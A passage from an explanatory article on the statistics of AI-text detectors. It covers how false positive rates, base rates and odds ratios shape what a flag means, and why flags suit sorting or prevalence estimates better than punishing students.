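| 100 (1%) | 80% | 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 100 (1%) | 17% | 1% | 17 | 99 | 15% |
| 100 (1%) | 70% | 0.02% | 70 | 2 | 97% |

When people edit their machine-written texts, the detector catches fewer of those texts but still flags just as many honest writers. The third row therefore shows the worst result, in which the detector flags 99 honest writers and 17 people who used machine-written text, and misses another 83 who did.

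As the last row shows, a detector that misses 30% of machine text but accuses almost nobody wrongly is better than one that misses 20% and wrongly accuses 1% of human writers. But the 0.02% false positive rate comes from scientific abstracts that no model had edited, and even there the true rate could be as high as 0.11%, which would mean 11 wrong flags instead of two. If many of the authors had let a model correct their grammar, there could be hundreds.

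A detector's flag multiplies the odds that a text is machine-written by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. If the detector catches 80% of machine text and wrongly flags 1% of human text, it multiplies the odds by 80. When one text in 100 is machine-written, a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 80:99, a little worse than even. If a teacher already thinks an essay is as likely to be machine-written as not, because two of the books it cites don't exist, the same flag raises the odds from 1:1 to 80:1.

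The second calculation works only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. If a teacher suspects an essay because it is bland and predictable, and then runs a classifier that measures how predictable the prose is, the teacher is mostly counting the same evidence twice.

A clean result is usually even weaker evidence. If a tenth of all texts are machine-written and the detection rate is 17%, a text that passes still has an 8.5% chance of being machine-written.

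### Sorting, counting and punishing

An editor can tolerate quite a few errors if a flag only decides what to read first. Suppose Clarke had put flagged stories at the bottom of the pile and looked at each one briefly before rejecting it. A false positive would have delayed an honest writer by a few days, and a miss would have taken no more of Clarke's time than he was already spending. Because so many of his submissions were machine-written, a flag was also more likely to be right. With automatic rejection, nobody would have read a wrongly flagged story, and its writer would never have learned why it was rejected.

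Researchers who estimate a total can tolerate errors too, provided that they know how common the errors are. In the table's second row, the detector flags 179 of 10,000 texts, and more than half of those flags are wrong. Yet correcting for both error rates, as in the earlier formula, gives

(1.79% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) = 1%,

which is exactly right. If the false positive rate is really 2%, however, the detector flags 278 texts and the same formula gives 2.3%, more than twice the true share. When a tenth of the texts are machine-written, the same mistake gives 11.1% instead of 10%. Estimates of a large share are therefore fairly safe, and estimates of a small one can be mostly error.

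Punishing people because of a flag alone could harm many innocent people, even if the false positive rate is low. Turnitin's detector checked more than 200 million papers in its first year. If students had written nearly all of them themselves, a false positive rate of 1% would have produced about 2 million false flags, and a rate of 0.02% would have produced about 40,000.

The risk also builds up over a degree. A student who hands in 20 honest essays, each with a 1% chance of a false positive, has an 18% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once if the errors are independent. The errors won't be independent for a student whose ordinary style resembles a model's, and she may have to defend herself repeatedly.

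A university can lower these risks by setting a very strict threshold and ignoring short texts and "mixed" labels, but some risk remains because it rarely knows what share of a class's work is machine-written or how much its students use models for honest editing. Before it punishes a student, it needs evidence that she can examine and answer, such as an invented source or a conversation in which she can't explain her own argument.
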